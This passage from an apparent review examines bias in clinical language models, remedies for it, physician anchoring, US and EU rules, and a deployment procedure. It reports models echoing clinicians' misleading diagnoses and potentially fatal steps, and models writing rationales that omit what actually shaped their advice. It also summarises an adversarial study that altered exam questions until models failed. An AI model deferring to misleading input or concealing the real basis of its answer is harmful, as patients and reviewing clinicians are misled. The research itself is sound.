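The July measure of stability had a weakness as well. It compared the wording of the model's reasoning across the three voices and counted a case as severely unstable if the texts were too dissimilar. The pipeline's second agent always wrote a summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a conclusion, and this fixed outline makes texts more similar even when their conclusions differ. The medical model BioMistral did well on both this measure and the gap despite performing badly, though Singh and colleagues did not count it as a success. Under the pipeline it scored 25.5%, no better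 than guessing, and its first agent produced a valid schema only 1.1% of the time, yet it had a gap of zero and the second-lowest rate of severe instability of the seven models.

BioMistral also failed when given only the instruction to ignore the patient's voice, producing no readable answer to any case. When the prompt for step-by-step reasoning included two worked examples, it gave a readable answer 54% of the time. A remedy that relies on a new instruction can work only if the model is able to follow it.

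### Rewriting judgmental notes

Rewriting has worked less well on doctors' notes. Huang and colleagues tested two remedies for stigmatizing language, using the model that had reacted most strongly to each patient's notes. These were DeepSeek-V3.1 for sickle cell disease, Qwen 3.5 for knee pain, Gemini 3.0 Flash for cirrhosis and Llama 4 for fibromyalgia. In one test, the model used its highest reasoning setting. In the other, it read definitions of doubting, blaming and maligning language, rewrote the note neutrally while keeping every objective fact, and then based its decision on the rewrite.

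Reasoning brought the decisions closer to those for the neutral note, but the models still chose less intensive care as the number of judgmental phrases grew. With the most judgmental cirrhosis notes, reasoning barely helped Gemini. Rewriting was less effective than reasoning, and neither did much to improve the models' stated attitudes toward the patient. Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognize stigmatizing language but are still influenced by it.

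This conflicts with the results for patients' stories, where rewriting narrowed the gap much more than reasoning did. The model did its own rewriting in both experiments, so a difference in rewriters can't explain the conflict.

The most likely explanation is that a model can easily tell a patient's metaphor about birds in a thicket from a clinical finding and rewrite it in clinical style, whereas a judgmental note is already in that style. The note's biased words, such as "claims" and "noncompliant", look like ordinary charting, so an instruction to write a proper clinical note doesn't clearly call for removing them.

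The judgmental notes also differ from the neutral ones in some of their facts, and a rewriter told to keep all objective information can't remove those differences. Even a perfect rewrite would give the model a less favorable record than the neutral note does, and that would cause some of the remaining difference in treatment.

The retelling experiment also used smaller models, which had at most 24 billion parameters and answered immediately, so rewriting may have given them their only chance to work through the case. The larger models in Huang and colleagues' test may have needed this less.

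Clinicians could rewrite the judgmental notes to separate these explanations. If the models' outputs then matched those for the neutral notes, the problem would be the models' own rewriting. Any difference that remained would come from the facts in the notes. With only four pairs of model and patient, the present result is a reason for caution about relying on automatic clean-up, but it doesn't prove that clean-up can't work.

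### Making the model wait

A remedy for errors caused by answering too soon has to change when the model answers. In MedEVM, where facts arrive one at a time, Feng and colleagues reran every case in which a model had answered before the evidence was sufficient. They blocked each early answer, deleted it from the conversation and sent the next fact. For example, if the evidence became sufficient at the twelfth fact, they blocked any answer at the seventh or tenth. From the twelfth fact on, the model could answer or keep waiting.

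| Model | Cases answered early | Correct originally | Correct after forced delay | Gain over all 1,050 cases (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 55.6% | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 522 | 32.6% | 76.2% | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1% | 82.8% | 13.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 166 | 45.8% | 79.5% | 5.3 |

Across all nine models, the delay raised accuracy on the early-answer cases by 29.6 to 48.4 points. It also turned 1.9% to 6.2% of these cases from right to wrong, some of them because the model never answered. The gain over the whole benchmark varies much more, because a model that seldom answers early gains little from waiting.

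This is strong evidence that early answering causes many of the errors, since the facts and the model were the same in both runs. A clinic couldn't use this as a remedy, because it requires knowing in advance when the evidence will become sufficient. MedEVM also does not penalize waiting, whereas a patient with a clot in the lungs may die during the delay.

A cruder rule, which requires no such knowledge, is to withhold the question until the record is complete. This suits tools that read finished notes more than tools that talk to patients. In MedEVM, switching on a model's thinking mode made models answer earlier, so it is not a substitute for withholding the question.

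### Checking the evidence before an answer counts

Feng and colleagues then built a system that tries to judge on its own when the evidence is sufficient. It adds three checks around the unchanged model. Each time a fact arrives, the system looks up pages in a reference wiki, compiled from published case reports, that lists the findings that distinguish easily confused diseases. The model then proposes a diagnosis or waits. If it proposes one, a second call to the same model reviews the proposal and must quote the patient's record in support. Ordinary software confirms that the quotation appears in the record. For the man with the fungus ball, the reviewer would need to quote something like the laboratory report on the tissue.

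Answers that fail the review become a decision to wait. Cases without an answer count as wrong.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system | No answer, alone | No answer, with the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% | 75.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% | 68.4% | 39.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 62.9% | 16.4% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2% | 78.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |
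| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% | 85.3% | 59.8% | 8.4% |

The gains range from 12.0 to 51.1 points. The system also reduced the share of outcomes that changed when the facts were reordered, from 28.5–44.5% to 0.9–4.5%.

The 51.1-point gain for Claude Opus 4.8 overstates the benefit of checking evidence. Without the system, it left almost 60% of cases unanswered. Among the cases it answered, it was right about 85% of the time without the system and 93% with it. In a test on 200 cases, Feng and colleagues removed the wiki and the reviewer, leaving only the system's response format and a shorter record of the model's earlier decisions to wait. These two features alone raised Claude's accuracy from 37.5% to 75.0%. Most of its improvement therefore came from getting it to answer more cases.

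For the other four models, the same stripped-down version did slightly worse than the model alone, so the gains come from the wiki and the reviewer. Removing the wiki lowered the five models' scores by 9.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the reviewer lowered them by 3.5 to 9.0. Medical knowledge explains only part of the wiki's effect on timing. Three randomly chosen pages raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy by only one point but cut its wrong early answers from 26.0% of cases to 12.5%. Almost any extra text seems to make the model more cautious.

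That caution prevents hasty answers while information is still arriving, but it can block correct answers when the model has the whole case from the start. On DiagnosisArena, which presents hard diagnostic questions this way, the full system changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +4.1 points. Every model did better without the reviewer, by 2.2 to 7.8 points. The wiki may also help less in ordinary clinics than in MedEVM, since the wiki and MedEVM both come from published case reports, which favor rare and puzzling diseases.

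### Training the model differently

These remedies all leave the model unchanged, so they have to be run again for every patient. Training could in principle remove the problem for all patients, but research on clinical models has mostly addressed other gaps.

Alkaeed and colleagues compared general and medical models of the same family and size, and found that medical training did not reliably make answers steadier under neutral rewording. Several medical models were among the most stable, but strong general models were comparably stable.

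The closest attempt at a training remedy concerns medical images. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, changed the way a model learns from its own attempts at a diagnosis. In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, the model writes several answers to each case, receives a reward for the correct ones and shifts toward whatever earned more. Patients from a large group supply most of the cases, so they have the most influence on what the model learns. EQPO divides the learning signal from each group by

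T = √N × r

where N is the number of cases from the group and r is the group's average reward. Small groups and groups on which the model does badly therefore count for more. If one group is 100 times as large as another and the model does equally well on both, the smaller group's share of the learning signal rises from about 1% to about 9%.

Dai and colleagues used EQPO, a method of reducing bias, to train models on seven sets of X-rays, CT scans, skin photographs, mammograms and ultrasound images, with patients grouped by age or sex where the data allowed. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct. For the medical model QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO made the largest F1 gap between groups 42.7% smaller than it was with ordinary training. For MedGemma 4B, even without information about patients' groups,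 EQPO raised F1 by 12.5% over earlier methods of reducing bias and lowered another measure of unfairness by 27.2%.

Reporting F1 alongside the gap helps guard against leveling down, where a method narrows the gap by making performance worse. One comparison method had a smaller gap than ordinary training (0.070 against 0.092) but also a lower F1 (0.264 against 0.301). Where group labels were missing, EQPO sorted cases by how difficult they were for the model. Difficulty was correlated with patients' real groups, but rare diseases are also difficult, so some of the extra weight may go to unusual illnesses instead of underserved patients.

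The experiment did not involve patients' stories. The same weighting could be applied to them with each voice as a group, but this would require training cases told in several voices. A model might learn patterns specific to the program that wrote those cases, so a fair test would use retellings from a different writer.

Another approach changes how training uses human judgments. People choose between two answers, and the model learns to produce what they prefer, even when their reasons are bad. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, then gives suspect choices less weight. On two general datasets built to provoke such biases, models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with a patient's own theory, the method might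 make medical models harder to mislead. However, it depends on the judging model detecting the bias, and the experiments did not include clinical models.

### The remedies compared

The changes below are not comparable from row to row, because the experiments used different tasks and measures of the gap.

| Remedy | Models tested | Change in gap | Change in accuracy | Known harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
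| Step-by-step reasoning | 11 open models, 3 to 24 billion parameters | 9.8 → 9.0 points | 57.9% → 61.6% | Wider gap in Llama 3.2 3B |
| Instruction to ignore the voice | Same 11 | 9.8 → 8.5 points | 57.9% → 57.6% | Leveling down; Mistral Small worse in every voice |
| Reasoning and instruction together | Same 11 | 9.8 → 7.7 points | 57.9% → 61.2% | Lower accuracy in Ministral 8B |
| Rewriting as a clinical vignette | Same 11 | 9.8 → 4.7 points | 57.9% → 60.2% | Invented details, lost facts; OpenBioLLM failed |
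| Fixed schema | Same 11 | 9.8 → 4.9 points | 57.9% → 53.1% | A quarter of the facts lost |
| Schema plus tools | Same 11 | 9.8 → 4.0 points | 57.9% → 50.8% | Marked voices 5.2 points worse |
| Instruction to remove irrelevant facts | Six leading models of late 2025 | Diagnosis 45 → 27 points; treatment 25 → 8 | Diagnosis 36% → 55%; treatment 51% → 63% | Leveling down in Grok 4.1; wider diagnostic gap in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
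| More reasoning about judgmental notes | DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 3.5, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Llama 4 | Smaller, not gone | Not measured | Little help with the most judgmental cirrhosis notes |
| Rewriting judgmental notes | Same four | Less improvement than with reasoning | Not measured | Bias can survive in a note that looks clean |
| Forced delay | Nine models in MedEVM | Not measured | 5.3 to 44.9 points higher over all cases | Some right answers lost; no cost counted for waiting |
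| Evidence checks before answering | Five models in MedEVM | Outcomes changed by reordering: 28.5–44.5% → 0.9–4.5% | 12.0 to 51.1 points higher | Reviewer blocks right answers when the case is complete |
| EQPO training | QoQ-Med3-8B, MedGemma 4B | Largest F1 gap 42.7% smaller (QoQ-Med3-8B) | F1 12.5% higher (MedGemma 4B) | Unknown for patients' stories, since the tests used images |

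## Using these models in clinics

Researchers tested most of these remedies on exam questions or published case reports, often with small or older models. A clinic has incomplete records, patients who may leave things out, and whatever software its supplier currently runs. The effects may differ in size there, and the remedies may help less.

### Models tested and models in use

| What the study varied | Study | Models |
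| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's voice | Singh and colleagues | 12 open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters |
| Patient's voice | Choudhury and Saha | Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters |
| Patient's mistaken belief | Zuo and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1-mini and four others |
| Judgmental notes | Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six others |
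| Order of the conversation | Srirag and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and four open models |
| Order of the facts | Feng and colleagues | Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models; Claude Opus 4.8 in the test of evidence checks |
| Social labels, emergency cases | Omar and colleagues, first version | Nine models of 2024, including GPT-4o |
| A relative's reassurance | Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health in January 2026 |

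Only the ChatGPT Health experiment tested a finished product, including the instructions and safeguards its maker added to the model. Some of the other experiments used models from 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones.

People now use such products on real health questions. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) names ChatGPT Health, for consumers, and Claude for Healthcare, for clinicians and organizations. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) reports that since December 3 any American practice has been able to connect OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, to its record system for free. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a system at an earlier stage.

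| Product | User | Text it works from | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT with linked health records | Patient | Patient's messages and chart | Ramaswamy's test of the January version |
| OpenEvidence Enterprise | Clinician | Clinician's question, patient's chart, hospital protocols, medical literature | No accuracy or outcome data in the launch announcement |
| Google's history-taking chatbot | Patient in a study | Patient's answers | 98 patients at one hospital, no comparison group |

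Results for one product are a poor guide to how another will behave. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, varying who told the story and with what emotion. The three models responded differently. When the text expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude hedged in 19.4% of cases but didn't switch to another treatment. No version of the prompt consistently brought a model closer to the specialists' consensus.

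### Text written with hindsight

People who write benchmark cases usually already know the diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured how much easier this makes the cases. They prepared several texts about each patient in 1,053 emergency admissions to one American hospital. One contained the information on record at arrival: sex, chief complaint, vital signs, urgency level, past illnesses, allergies and family history. Another was a summary of the kind benchmark builders use, written by a language model from the later notes. A third was the history section of the discharge summary.

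Four open models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Phi-4) then picked the diagnosis from 50 groups of diseases.

| Text the models read | Correct diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| Sex and chief complaint only | 25.2% |
| Record available on arrival | 25.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The accuracy gap between the summary and the arrival record stayed at about 14 points when Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnostic terms from every version, so the gap wasn't simply due to the later texts naming the disease. Writing style didn't explain it either, since rewriting the arrival record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. The gap was 11 points in a second group of 1,091 patients. The words that most strongly indicated the diagnosis were often symptom terms, such as "melena" (black, bloody stools) for bleeding in the gut.

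Some of the gap between the summary and the arrival record comes from information a doctor could have gathered at the time. The arrival record in this database has no doctor's account of the present illness, and a doctor who asked about the patient's stools might have learned of the melena within minutes. Zhu and colleagues therefore call their figure an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. The figure also comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters. When six models could order examinations before answering, the gap was smaller, at 7.2 points, and the models' ranking hardly changed. A benchmark may therefore still help a clinic choose between models, even though it overstates how often they will be right.

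The first two rows of the table are nearly identical, so vital signs and past history added almost nothing to the chief complaint. The triage models in Srirag's experiment relied on the chief complaint similarly. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports a related weakness in 21 public models, which did better with comprehensive information but had trouble listing possible diagnoses when information was scarce.

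Pan and colleagues took MedQA questions that a model had answered correctly and had another program alter them for up to five rounds, choosing each alteration based on the model's last answer. The program could add a distracting story, a misleading cue, extra answer options or an impossible body measurement. The models ended up wrong on 94% of these questions, and o4-mini, the most robust, was wrong on 69%. This shows how easily someone can make a model fail by deliberately trying. Patients don't keep revising their messages until the model gets them wrong, so the 94% is not an estimate of errors in a clinic.

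Nobody has a good estimate yet of how well these models work in clinics. According to a review that Epocrates summarizes, nearly all the data on medical AI come from vignettes and simulated tasks, and most studies predate reasoning models.

### One patient from message to decision

In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old woman with heart failure who cleans offices at night writes to her clinic: "Sunday on the stairs it was like somebody shut a door on my breath. My sister says it's my heart again. I can't lose another shift, so can it wait till Thursday?"

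| Stage | Text at that stage | What enters | What disappears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message | As above | Metaphor, a relative's diagnosis, a fact about work | Nothing yet |
| Intake summary | "Known heart failure. More breathless since Sunday. No chest pain." | A diagnosis in first place, an invented negative | The sudden onset, the job |
| Record | Reason for visit: "heart failure". Flag: "frequent emergency visitor" | Two labels | Her own words, unless the clinic keeps them |
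| Model's advice | Worsening heart failure; raise the diuretic, see her on Thursday | An apparent second opinion | The possibility of a clot |
| Clinician's decision | Agrees | Extra confidence | A reason to test for a clot |

Shortness of breath on the stairs suggests a clot in the lungs as well as heart failure, and the patient needs an assessment the same day. No single step looks reckless, because the summary reads well, the reason for the visit is plausible, and the model's advice follows from the information it received.

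The theory in the patient's message came from her sister, but it could have come from another chatbot. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians increasingly see patients who are convinced of a diagnosis that AI gave them. A clinic's model may therefore be responding to an earlier model's mistake, repeated in the patient's words. Patients can also get little help from a chatbot that could give the right answer. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that many people don't know how to use a chatbot's medical knowledge effectively.

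At intake, the summary drops the patient's phrase "like somebody shut a door" and so omits the sudden onset. In the experiments described in the previous section, automatic rewriting of such accounts lost facts and invented negative findings. The most encouraging evidence about this stage comes from Google's study, in which physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to up to six. With no stops among 98 patients, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%, and the study had no comparison group.

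The recorded diagnosis can then make later readers less likely to consider others. Physicians in Ly's study of veterans tested less often for a clot after such a line, and a frequent-visitor flag lowered sick patients' priority in Jarrett's triage experiment. The same record could bias a model against a clot diagnosis even before the clinician asks it a question.

The summary left out her job, which should have been passed along to the end of the chain. Her job doesn't make a clot less urgent, but it explains why she may refuse to come in, and a clinician who knows about it can plan around it by offering a visit before her shift or a letter to her employer. The record also added a social fact that wasn't relevant to the diagnosis.

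### When two sets of errors meet

The usual argument for keeping a clinician in charge is that the clinician will catch the model's mistakes. This check works best when the two make different mistakes. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, and the clinician and the model are each wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 4% of cases and they disagree in 32%. When they agree, they are wrong about 6% of the time.

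Now suppose the same notes often mislead them both, so that both are wrong in 15% of cases. Each is as accurate as before, but they disagree in only 10% of cases, and when they agree they are wrong 17% of the time. They agree more often, and their agreement feels just as reassuring, but it is weaker evidence that they are right.

According to Seugling, a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of canceling out. This can happen even when the clinician and chatbot start from different notes, because each can also mislead the other.

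In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 21 settings on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model answered from the case alone, then again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and instructions to do its own analysis. When an expert's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often, though the researchers acknowledge that some of this increase is copying. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average.

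The misleading lists also recommended harmful next steps, which clinicians graded by how badly they could hurt the patient.

| Model | Change in including the right diagnosis (points) | Potentially fatal steps repeated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −29.8 | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning | Between −1.7 and −4.4 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, highest reasoning | +0.2 | 11.1% |

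The percentages in the last column appear to be based on only 27 steps and to count a step if the model repeated it in any of 20 runs, so the rate in a single reply would be lower. Still, newer models with reasoning were much harder to mislead, which suggests that the problem is smaller in current products than in the older results for convinced patients and doctors.

The same steering appeared when real physicians used a model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. In a sample of 58 cases, the model listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it saw them before answering, and 3% of the time when it answered first. A physician who takes the model's agreement as confirmation may therefore be seeing their own diagnoses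 repeated.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six cases with optional help from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the suggestions. One flawed suggestion proposed ALS for a woman whose drooping eyelids and antibodies pointed to myasthenia gravis, and cited a muscle test that wasn't in the case. Physicians given the flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, so training alone doesn't solve the problem, though the trial can't show whether it helped. About 30% never consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

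In an earlier trial of 457 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw systematically biased predictions from a model. Showing them which part of the X-ray the model had used did little to help.

Citations can make physicians more likely to accept a model's wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance (2026)*, physicians answered questions alone and then with a model. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if they found no support for the model's answer in its sources, but only 35% of the time if they judged that a source supported it. The study did not randomly assign supporting sources, so physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have read its sources generously. But the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the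 idea that cited answers are safe.

Time pressure probably adds to the effect. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)* weighted an AI estimate almost as heavily as their own, and anchored on it more when they were rushed.

### Who should answer first

Anchoring is a reason for clinicians to form a view before they see the model's. According to Bihorac, Brode recommends this in a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and asks developers to design their software to allow it. The trials don't clearly support it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they saw the model's opinion after forming their own, and 85% when they saw the model's first. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the model's opinion first.

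That model averaged 87% on these cases by itself, so following it usually helped. Seeing its answer first might do harm when the model is wrong, but the trial didn't vary the model's accuracy. Another experiment did vary accuracy, having 48 physicians listen to heart sounds alongside an AI that became less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not make the physicians more accurate overall.

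There is better evidence on whether a clinician should tell the model her own judgment. She can write down her impression, ask the model without mentioning it, and then compare the model's answer with hers. If they disagree, she can share her reasoning in a second message, which keeps the benefit that Lopez and colleagues found with expert input. Admitting doubt also helps. In their experiment, telling GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the gains from good ones.

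None of this removes an error already in the record. If the reason for the visit is wrongly recorded as "heart failure", a clinician who reaches a conclusion independently of the model can still make the same mistake, because both relied on the same entry. Catching the error requires giving the clinician or the model what the patient wrote.

### What the law requires

American and European rules in this area may change, so a clinic should check the official text before signing a contract.

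The main American rule on discrimination comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. A 2024 regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.210, bars health providers that receive federal health funding from discriminating on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025 it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure those traits, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The regulation defines these tools broadly enough to include a language model that supports clinical decisions.

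The regulation suits a scoring formula, which has a list of inputs, better than a model that reads free text. A patient's race may be written in a note or only implied by a name or neighborhood. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell a provider that race isn't an input, even though the model's output depends on it. Income, housing and insurance aren't protected traits, but they can act as proxies for them. PYMNTS's *AI, Medicine, and Social Determinants of Health Data* (2026) describes this risk as acute when medical AI uses social data. A clinic that tests only for the traits listed in the regulation would miss much of what the label-swap experiments measured.

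The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under federal law, decision support software does not count as one if it doesn't analyze images or signals, works from medical information, advises a health professional, and lets that professional independently review the basis for its advice. Software that advises patients directly is not exempt. The FDA's January 2026 guidance is somewhat more permissive than the previous version about software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

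The condition about independent review is the hardest for a language model to meet. A model can write a fluent rationale that leaves out what influenced its answer, as when models followed a drug advertisement, usually without mentioning it. A clinician who checks the rationale may therefore not be reviewing the actual basis for the advice.

Payers also set rules. According to Seugling, Medicare's November 2026 guidance on annual wellness visits allows AI to pull histories from the record, reconcile medication lists and draft the prevention plan, as long as a clinician reviews each. The guidance doesn't allow AI to be used for the cognitive assessment.

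The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs an outside body's approval. It separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Hospitals that use high-risk systems must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the systems work, keep logs and assign trained people to oversee them. Under the Act as published in 2024, these rules would apply to triage systems from August 2, 2026 and to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. A hospital should have its supplier confirm in writing which date now applies to its product.

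Under a separate European law, the European Health Data Space, countries will begin exchanging patient summaries across borders in March 2029 and discharge reports in March 2031, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Models used in hospitals will then have to read more notes that follow another country's habits of wording and order.

### A deployment procedure

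No trial has tested a complete procedure for introducing such a model safely. Evidence supports parts of the procedure below, and the rest is based on judgment.

| Step | Evidence | Judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test the exact product on local cases | Effects differ widely between models and settings | Which cases, and how many |
| Set stop thresholds in advance | None directly | All the numbers |
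| Show the original account beside any rewrite | Rewrites lose and invent facts | Whether busy clinicians will read it |
| Get the model's opinion before sharing the clinician's | Models repeat clinicians' diagnoses and harmful steps | Whether patients do better as a result |
| Monitor by patient group | Earlier algorithms failed particular groups unnoticed | Which groups, outcomes and alarm levels |
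| Retest after every change | Reasoning settings alone change how easily a model is misled | How long an old test stays valid |

**Local testing.** The clinic should draw cases from its own patients and use only the text that existed when the decision was made. A discharge summary would bring back the hindsight that Zhu and colleagues measured. The clinic can write and score the versions of each case using the protocol for paired tests, with separate questions for advice that should stay the same and advice that should change. It has to test the product itself, including the supplier's hidden instructions and any intake summary, because even a sound model may be given a bad summary. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a case from before language models in which hospitals widely deployed an algorithm for predicting sepsis that later turned out to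 perform poorly at standard alert levels.

After that, the product can run on real cases for a few weeks without showing its advice to clinicians. This reveals problems that written cases can't, such as those caused by messages with photographs or records in two languages, without putting patients at risk.

A clinic that sets its thresholds for rejecting a product after seeing the test results will be tempted to choose ones the product has passed. It could instead decide beforehand to reject any product whose penalty for a marked voice could plausibly be 5 points or more. If 24% of cases change between versions, the 95% interval with 300 cases extends about 5.5 points either side of the measured penalty, so even a product with a measured penalty of zero would fail. With 750 cases, the interval extends about 3.5 points, and a product could pass with a measured penalty below 1.5 points.

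Missed emergencies need their own threshold because an average can hide them. If a model is confirmed to have sent even one emergency patient home because of the wording, a reasonable rule is to stop the launch until someone has explained the error. A model could pass with no misses in 300 emergencies and still have a true miss rate of 1%.

Clinicians should see the patient's own words on the same screen as the summary, with anything the summary added marked as unconfirmed. For the woman with heart failure, a glance at "somebody shut a door on my breath" could be enough to check the summary. The model should also receive both texts, since a rewrite can lose facts. No trial has measured how often clinicians look at the original or whether looking at it changes what they do.

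To monitor the model, the clinic should log its advice separately from the clinician's decision, because otherwise the clinician's corrections will hide the model's errors. It can then count how many patients in each group needed emergency care within a few days of the model rating them as non-urgent. The clinic shouldn't aim for equal rates of advice across groups, since one group may really be sicker. The groups should include those the law protects, as well as patients who are uninsured, are unhoused or write in a second language.

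The same review explains why outcomes also need scrutiny, describing a care-management algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted costs and so reflected existing inequities. Counts of emergency visits can also mislead, because an uninsured patient who gets bad advice may go to another hospital or stay home, and so never be counted. Phoning a few of these patients would be more useful than calculating the statistics more precisely.

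Small groups also make alarms unreliable. If a clinic sees 50 unhoused patients a month and the model misses an emergency in 4% of them, the monthly number of misses will usually vary from zero to five by chance alone. Pooling several months helps, as does rerunning the paired test on a schedule, since it doesn't depend on which patients came in.

**Retesting.** The clinic should repeat the test when the model version changes, and also when the prompt, intake form or reasoning setting changes, since these can matter as much. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, misleading clinicians lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points with reasoning off and by 1.7 to 4.4 points with it on. A supplier that switched reasoning off to save money would make the product less safe, even though the model's name stayed the same. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of every such change and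 let the clinic go back to the earlier version. The clinic should also keep its test cases private so that they don't end up in the next model's training data.
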